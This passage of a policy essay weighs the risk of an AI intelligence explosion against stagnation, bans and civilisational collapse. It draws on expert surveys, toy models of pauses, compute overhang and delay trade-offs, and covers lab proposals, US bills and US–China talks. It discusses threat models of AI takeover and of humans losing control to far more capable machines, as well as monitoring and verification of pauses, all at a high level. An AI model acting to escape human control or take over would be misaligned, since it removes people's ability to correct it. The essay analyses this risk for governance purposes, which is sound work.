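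The experts may have been too cautious as well. Their median forecast was that the best model would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Survey answers can be compared with the break-even point, though no survey has asked exactly the right question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent under most wordings and 10 per cent under one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

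These are overall chances, but the break-even point is the chance of catastrophe once an explosion has begun. A researcher who answers 5 per cent and thinks an explosion has a 50 per cent chance of happening is putting the risk from the explosion itself at up to 10 per cent. The typical answer is therefore above the break-even point in the basic example, but below it in most of the variations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to comparing the outcomes directly. In May and June, the institute asked experts about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. In the fast case, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any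 cause was 15 per cent. Experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the fast case and about 30 per cent in the slow one.

Those answers support ranking AI above war and natural disease if progress is fast. However, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave billions of survivors. The categories also overlap, since an AI-designed virus or an AI-provoked war would be both an AI catastrophe and a possible cause of collapse. Some of the experts argued that AI is becoming so closely tied to other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

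Surveys that define catastrophe more loosely give more alarming results, but these are weak evidence about permanent loss. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT FutureTech in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. But the study counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and many hurricanes and financial crises have exceeded that.

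### Forecasts of bans and pauses

Forecasters think government restrictions on AI are more likely than an international agreement to limit it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert saw a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by 2030. In June 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus saw about a 40 per cent chance of American limits on computing capacity before 2050, and a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit advanced AI.

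Broader treaties looked more likely. In mid-2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19 per cent chance of such a treaty by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040, but a treaty that only monitored AI development would count. On the play-money market Manifold, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gave a 23 per cent chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033. That figure reflects little more than the opinions of nine traders.

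These forecasts all predate METR's assessment of Anthropic and the November elections, which probably made restrictions more likely. They also predate Amodei's and Altman's public support for slowing down. In mid-2025, Metaculus' *Labs pausing large training runs* (2024) gave a 2.5 per cent chance that a leading company would announce a safety pause before 2026.

Real forecasts can now replace the invented rates. A 9 per cent chance of a US–China agreement over two and a half years is nearly 4 per cent a year. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is about 33 per cent a year. If both rates held, superintelligence would arrive before the agreement about nine times in ten. The experts' 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 2 per cent a year, and at that rate AGI would arrive before the agreement just over one time in three. These results are rough because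 the forecasts measure different milestones, but the difference between them comes entirely from when people expect advanced AI.

### Why the rates are neither constant nor independent

The danger from an intelligence explosion would probably be concentrated near the end. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models an 18-month takeoff from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. AI takes about 15 months to get halfway and three to cover the rest. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger also falls in those last three months, which makes the average monthly hazard 15 times as high as before. A government that first became alarmed at the halfway point would have about 12 weeks to act.

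Gan's figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. The pattern still matters, because a forecaster who projected the rate of the first 15 months forward would badly underestimate what came next.

Opposition also responds to AI progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the odds of regulation to rise "massively" as AGI approached, and the odds of war to rise too. A faster explosion therefore raises the rate of events that could prevent it, but leaves less time for them to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents similarly agreed that fast progress raises risk by shortening the time governments and societies have to adapt.

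Invented figures can again illustrate which effect is stronger. Suppose the yearly rate at which governments impose an effective halt starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points each year. The chance of a halt is then 71 per cent during a five-year takeoff but only 11 per cent during an 18-month one. If the faster takeoff frightened people enough to make the rate rise three times as quickly, the chance would still be only 29 per cent. A halt becomes likely in the short takeoff only if opposition grows far faster than that or begins building before the takeoff does.

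The campaign against data centers has already given it a head start. Governments can also move quickly when the executive acts alone. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not restrict what Anthropic built. Officials can react to a released model within days, but the important part of a takeoff would involve unreleased models, which officials may know little about.

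Accidents may also come too late to help. The median expert in the institute's survey saw a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 16 per cent chance by 2031. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2028, the disaster that Klee expected to turn the public against AI would probably not have happened yet.

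Mowshowitz adds that, before superintelligence is complete, people could reach what he calls the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer affect the outcome for practical purposes. He thinks this could happen in 2027, though he considers that unlikely. He rejects any plan that needs more time than that, as well as any that would fail if AI took longer.

A long AI takeoff makes a halt more likely because it gives opponents years to build alliances, pass laws and win court cases, as opponents of nuclear power did. But they may also lose support as more people come to rely on AI for their work or health.

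The risk of a halt breaking down would also change over time. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so two years into it the rival would need less than six months. This leaves each side less and less time to discover cheating and respond, and voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Cheaper monitoring would extend that period. The result depends on assumed national interests, but it is another reason to doubt that a pause would last for ever. That doubt lowers the break-even point for the explosion.

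### Which risk each standard favours

If the forecasts of late 2026 are right, an intelligence explosion is the most likely of these risks. If AGI arrives around 2050 instead, a backlash is comparably likely. Either way, temporary setbacks are more likely than permanent ones, so anyone who mainly wants to avoid a lost decade has good reason to worry about war, regulation and a collapse in investment.

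An intelligence explosion is more clearly the greatest risk when judged by permanence. A society can repeal a ban and survivors of a collapse can rebuild factories, but people who have lost control to far more capable machines may have no way to regain it. Extinction is irreversible whatever its cause. The main exception is that a ban might last as long as a loss of control if cheap surveillance let a government enforce it indefinitely.

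The risks rank differently by loss per year, with stagnation the mildest. A collapse that killed billions of people would be far worse, even if recovery followed. An intelligence explosion has the widest range of possible outcomes, from extinction to an end to most disease. It could also do serious harm without killing anyone. For example, the institute's median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

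Stagnation and collapse remain the greater risks on the literal reading of progress, whatever the rates. On the wider reading, the break-even test applies, and an intelligence explosion is the greater risk on most current forecasts unless its chance of going wrong is very low.

### Delay against permanent loss

Slowing AI down would cost the present generation something, and it is worth doing only if the time makes AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a condition for this. A pause leaves existing AI systems in use, so some danger continues at a monthly rate w. Meanwhile safety research reduces all later danger at a monthly rate m. If R is the total hazard still to come after the pause, then a pause lowers the overall risk when:

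m × R > w

A remaining hazard of 1 means a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. With w at 0.01 and m at 0.05, a 12-month pause would cut that chance to 47 per cent. If safety research achieved nothing, the same pause would raise it from 63 to 67 per cent, because people would have spent another year exposed to existing systems.

People alive today might accept a large risk to avoid delay. Bostrom supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by holding death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. Building it now, with a chance x that it kills everyone, then lengthens the average life if:

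(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. So the result depends heavily on a cure for ageing, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

Even on this narrow view, waiting is often better than building immediately. If AI gets safer over time, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years, though it can be zero if the initial risk is low. The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and also when it is very slow, because waiting then achieves little. Discounting future years by 3 per cent annually lengthens the best delay, because distant centuries of life then count for less.

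A LessWrong reader objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more complex view. That seems right, because the 97 per cent figure is based on average lifespan, and few people would accept a gamble that would probably kill everyone, even if a small chance of living for centuries raised the average.

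The disagreement with those who count future generations is clearest for a one-year delay. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If people have 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, about 2.5 per cent of them die each year. A year's delay then benefits people now alive overall only if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points. Actual deaths, at 170,000 a day, are only about 0.75 per cent of the population a year, because so many people are young. At that rate, a cut of 0.6 points is enough, so assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays.

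If we give equal weight to everyone who might live over the next million years, delaying superintelligence by a year loses about a millionth of the future, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. A 50-year delay would need to cut it by only about 0.004 points. But at present death rates about three billion people would die during those 50 years, some of whom superintelligence might have saved. Many people would find it wrong to ask so much of the living for so small a reduction in risk, even if the calculation supports it.

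Long delays also put the long-term future at risk, because they might never end. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent but had a 6 per cent chance of becoming permanent. If a permanent pause counts as a total loss, the chance of a good long-term future would fall slightly, from 90 to 89 per cent (0.94 × 0.95). With a 1 per cent chance of permanence, it would rise to 94 per cent. People who care most about future generations therefore have the strongest reason to want a pause that can end.

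## What each view implies for governance

People who fear stagnation generally want technology to advance faster, while people who fear an intelligence explosion want AI to advance more slowly. Both groups think their policy would make the future safer. Each may be right about a different kind of danger, because delay increases some risks and advancing technology creates others.

### Whether speed adds to the danger

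In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that a state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, comes from being in a vulnerable condition, so it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk, or transition risk, comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting ten years adds ten years of state risk, but it changes the step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer.

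*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) gives two reasons why faster technological development may lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it gets rich sooner. Richer people will give up more consumption for safety because an extra dollar means less to them and they have a better future to lose. The abstract of a newer version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

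The first of these reasons is easy to illustrate with invented figures. Suppose humanity needs 100 years at the normal pace to develop technologies that would protect it from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Until then it faces a state risk of 0.5 per cent a year. Developing the technologies also requires risky experiments, which add 0.1 per cent a year at the normal pace. If v is the speed of progress and 1 is normal, the period of danger lasts 100/v years. If the yearly danger from experiments rises in proportion to speed, then:

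total hazard = 0.5/v + 0.1

The experiments contribute 0.1 at any speed, because people do the same experiments over a shorter time. But hurried experiments may each be more dangerous. If the yearly danger from them rises with the square of speed, then:

total hazard = 0.5/v + 0.1 × v

| Speed of progress | Years of danger | Chance of catastrophe, experiments equally safe at any speed | Chance of catastrophe, hurried experiments more dangerous |
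|---|---|---|---|
| Half normal | 200 | 67% | 65% |
| Normal | 100 | 45% | 45% |
| 2.2 times normal | 45 | 28% | 36% |
| 5 times normal | 20 | 18% | 45% |
| 10 times normal | 10 | 14% | 65% |

Slowing down is a mistake in both columns. In the last column, though, the safest speed is about 2.2 times normal, and ten times normal is as dangerous as half normal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's progress in a decade. That speed is in the bottom row, where the chance of catastrophe could be 14 or 65 per cent, depending on the column.

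The most important assumption is therefore how steeply the danger of experiments rises with speed. A passage from the newer version, quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), makes the same point. If the danger rises more than proportionally, faster growth increases transition risk, but the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. Nobody has measured how steeply the danger rises for AI.

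The model's argument also depends on humanity being able to reach a safe state. Aschenbrenner's original version of *Existential Risk and Growth* warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if economic growth adds a lot of danger and research quickly gets harder. Against the second reason, that wealth buys safety, a commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat, however rich they are. This objection applies strongly to AI, since the richest companies and countries are racing to build it.

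Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) considers the opposite case, in which stopping is safe. It asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, according to the abstract that Crawford (2023) posted in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*. In a simple version of the problem, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction. People should continue until a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in it. Beyond that point, the risk of extinction outweighs the extra consumption.

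Suppose a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when the total risk would be about 4 per cent.

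Jones's answer thus depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. If that value falls fast enough, a planner will tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. As in Bostrom's calculation, longer lives would change the answer, because people value extra years of life far more than extra consumption once they are rich.

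The two models are more compatible than they seem. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model shows why permanent stagnation is dangerous, and Jones's shows why wealth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction. Someone could accept both and support faster work on vaccines but slower work on superintelligence.

### The case for fewer limits

If stagnation is the greater danger, governments should make it easier to build and invent. They would issue permits for data centers and power stations faster, regulate AI lightly and refuse to ban it. The United States might also replace state AI laws with one federal law to avoid repeating what happened with nuclear power, where opponents could stop a project by winning in any one of several places.

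Some accelerationists also claim that faster development would be safer. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model to suggest that it may be. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

The model gives accelerationists less support than they need, because it covers technological development as a whole. The dangers that grow with delay come mainly from existing weapons and pathogens, so the strongest case is for speeding up defences against them. AI could help, but much of the work can be done with existing AI models.

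Light regulation could also backfire. If Klee is right that an AI disaster would lead to rules as strict as those for nuclear reactors, people who fear a ban have reason to want safety tests. A federal law that overrode state rules without replacing them would save companies some paperwork but make such a disaster more likely.

### The case for slowing AI down

If an intelligence explosion is the greater danger, governments should first monitor and limit the use of AI to improve AI. More than 20 researchers argued this in a September 2026 paper summarised by the Centre for the Governance of AI. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

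GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the paper tentatively extrapolates that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

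The AI researchers who warn of an intelligence explosion want outside auditors inside the leading companies, and reports on how much research AI does and how fast models are improving. They also propose a limit on how fast capabilities advance, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and verification tools for international agreements. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) notes that they consider an explosion far from certain, since shortages of computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it. They want to act now because there may be no time once an explosion begins.

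In June, Anthropic had already proposed in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. The company expected to take part if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who was in the lead.

Critics doubted both Anthropic's plan for a slowdown and its motive for proposing one. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and thought Anthropic wanted to keep going at full speed. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal a rhetorical play before the company sold shares to the public. The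 suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic promised to stop only if every rival verifiably stops, and it won't have to act on that promise until someone builds the means of verification. But doubts about Anthropic's promise don't show whether an agreement could work.

Christiano wants companies to act sooner. In his November interview with Patel, he argued that they should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that companies "should stop that right now". With present security, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American company would then find it very hard to slow down, even if it saw its models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026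 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

Christiano's proposal targets the right part of the problem if software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, but it would be hard to enforce. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a small team testing new algorithms would be even easier to hide.

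Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing AI development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to improve later models. This would lengthen each round of self-improvement, and Ord expected the length of these rounds to be the main limit on the speed of an intelligence explosion. But companies could continue their research with the previous model during the wait.

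In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, AI would take over AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that using this shorter wait throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

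Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations would reach the dangerous level, which makes the total wait 84 days. Even that would have little effect if making AI safe takes years. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research first and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

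### Unused compute after a pause

Critics of a pause warn that it could make later progress more sudden. If companies kept buying chips while they were forbidden to train better models, they would have far more computing power when the pause ended. AI researchers call this stored-up capacity a compute overhang.

Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff shows how large the effect might be. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research runs twice as fast with four times as much compute. After a two-year pause, companies would have 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. By Gan's equations, the takeoff would last about six and a half months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the end of takeoff by only about a year. If compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for chip sales, the takeoff after the pause would last almost nine months.

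The critics are therefore right that progress could be more sudden, but it could still be safer. Gan's illustrative scenario gives uninterrupted development a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If safety research continues at its usual pace through the two years, the same equations reduce this to about 28 per cent, despite the faster takeoff. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, the chance rises to about 92 per cent, because the short takeoff that follows leaves them little time to learn. (Both results assume a single group of developers with no rival.)

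How researchers use the time therefore matters much more than the stored chips. The 28 per cent figure may be too optimistic, though, because in Gan's equations a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster gains are more dangerous, as in the last column of the earlier table, some of the benefit disappears.

Governments could reduce the rush by limiting how much compute companies use for AI research and raising the limit gradually after the pause. They could also restrict new chips during the pause. If compute stopped growing, the takeoff in Gan's model would still last 18 months. Data-center moratoria do little alone but would be more useful as part of such an agreement.

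Growing compute also limits how long an agreement can last. In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable for 19 months. This would rise to 25.5 months if each side did a matching amount of verified safety research, or to almost 32 if the cost of monitoring were halved. If monitoring cost twice as much as Gan assumes, the agreement could not begin. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the US and China, includes a five-year pause. On these figures, neither improvement alone would sustain a pause that long, so Plan A's limits on chips would have to be strict.

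### Whether a pause would end

wolajacy's objection is that progress might not resume at all. In the short run AI depends on investment, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably cause an AI winter, a long period in which funding dries up. Cheaper chips would then be the only thing still driving progress.

That would mean a long delay, but probably not a permanent one. If chip performance for the same price kept improving by 49 per cent a year, the same training run would cost about a tenth as much after six years and about a hundredth as much after 12. The improvement would probably slow during a slump, since chipmakers would have less to spend on research. But training would still get cheaper each year, making it easier for some company or country to start again.

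wolajacy's objection also conflicts with the warning about unused compute. Companies will build up a huge stock of chips only if investors keep paying for them. If investors leave, there will be much less computing power waiting when the pause ends. A pause could cause some of both problems, for instance if companies bought chips for a year and then ran out of money, but the worst version of one makes the worst version of the other unlikely.

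Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development, once paused, would not restart for an extremely long time. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worry to a burning man refusing to be put out in case he can never get warm again. This is a good reply to fears about the next thousand years, but it is less comforting to someone now aged 60, because the American halt in reactor building lasted for decades after changes in the demand and interest rates that had helped cause it.

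In 2023 Bostrom worried about a "permafrost", a permanent stigma against AI, which he thought unlikely but possible. His view falls between these positions. Even a small chance of permanence matters, because a pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent improves the long-term future only if the pause has less than about a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent.

An expiry rule could help keep that chance low. The pause would lapse on a fixed date unless lawmakers voted to renew it, and it could end earlier if companies met stated conditions. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Christiano's demand for better security would be a useful condition because companies can work towards it and outsiders can test it. "Until AI is safe" would be a poor condition because, as Barnett observed, nobody knows how to prove that AI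 is safe.

If a pause has an expiry date, companies may simply wait for it, and the pause may end before the safety work is finished. If lawmakers renew the pause every time, the expiry date achieves nothing. Enforcement is also difficult. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered Dan Hendrycks's call for a pause by saying that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". His claim is more plausible for a ban lasting many decades than for a short pause.

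### What governments are considering

Local data-center moratoria slow construction somewhat but do not make any model safer, because they do not restrict how companies train or test their models. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of Brookings argue that moratoria are not a substitute for oversight.

Three proposals in Congress would increase oversight of AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

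The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the September paper recommends, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it passed early in 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028, by which time Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have taken over AI research. Requiring approval before release would also not cover the unreleased models that matter most in a takeoff. Amodei thinks governments should also be able to block dangerous internal training and use.

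In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks many scenarios in which humanity avoids catastrophe require a pause or aggressive slowdown within six to 12 months. He therefore recommends persuading the companies directly or lobbying California. He would turn to Congress or the White House only after an incident about ten times as serious as the one at Hugging Face. That advice makes sense if his forecast is right, but if AGI is still ten years away, a carefully written federal law would probably do more good than a hurried state one.

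The United States and China have begun to talk, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it would not reveal a secret training run. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after talks in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said AI should remain under human control.

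### Preparing without knowing which risk is greater

Some measures are useful whichever danger is greater, most clearly defences against pandemics and nuclear war, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping emergency food. They make a collapse less likely or easier to survive. They also make it safer to develop AI slowly, because less can go wrong in the meantime. If they cut the yearly state risk in the first worked example by three quarters, the chance of catastrophe at normal speed would fall from 45 to 20 per cent. If hurried experiments are more dangerous, the safest speed would fall from 2.2 times normal to about 1.1.

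MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, recommend preparing political institutions as well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology might speed up like this, but human thinking and election schedules would not.

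Their six proposals are:

- Prevent a small group from gaining extreme power, for instance by spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries.
- Help responsible and accountable people to be in charge of developing superintelligence.
- Build AI tools that improve forecasting, negotiation and public decisions.
- Remove rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI.
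- Start designing institutions for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space.
- Help more people understand what an intelligence explosion would involve.

Better decision tools and fewer pointless rules would be worth having even if AI progress stalled. Work on institutions for dividing up resources in space could be wasted, but designing them now takes little effort. The case for spreading data centers across many countries is less clear, because it would make it harder for one government to seize control of advanced AI, but an agreed pause would then need more signatories and inspectors.

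The think tank RAND also recommends preparing for several futures. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), it wants the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, including on technology to verify agreements and plans for responding to crises. Verification technology is a particularly good investment because it takes years to develop and would be needed for either a pause or a slowdown. People who fear stagnation might still object that governments are more likely to use a power once they have it.

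The table judges the main measures under each view.

| Measure | If stagnation is the greater risk | If an explosion is the greater risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center moratoria | Harmful, because they delay computing and power that researchers could use | Weak alone, but useful for limiting unused compute during an agreed pause |
| Faster permits and federal override of state laws | Helpful, unless weaker rules lead to an accident and a ban | Permits speed up AI, and an override is harmful unless federal rules are at least as strict |
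| Audits and incident reporting | Worth a modest cost if they prevent such an accident | Essential, but only if someone can act on the findings |
| Waiting periods before new models do AI research | A delay of a few months | Helpful, but too short to solve hard safety problems |
| Conditional pause with an expiry rule | A serious risk if lawmakers keep renewing it | The strongest protection if rivals join and safety research makes progress |
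| US bills of December 2026 | Approval before release could delay useful products | Helpful, but some powers may start too late |
| US–China talks | Good if they prevent war, worrying if they lead to a permanent joint ban | Necessary for a long pause, but without agreed limits so far |
| Pandemic and nuclear preparedness | Good, because it protects the civilisation that makes progress possible | Good, because it makes waiting safer |
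| Forethought's early preparation | Mostly good, especially better tools for government | Good, but it does not slow an explosion |

People with different forecasts can support some of the same measures. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Both think even a 20 per cent chance requires a serious plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty.
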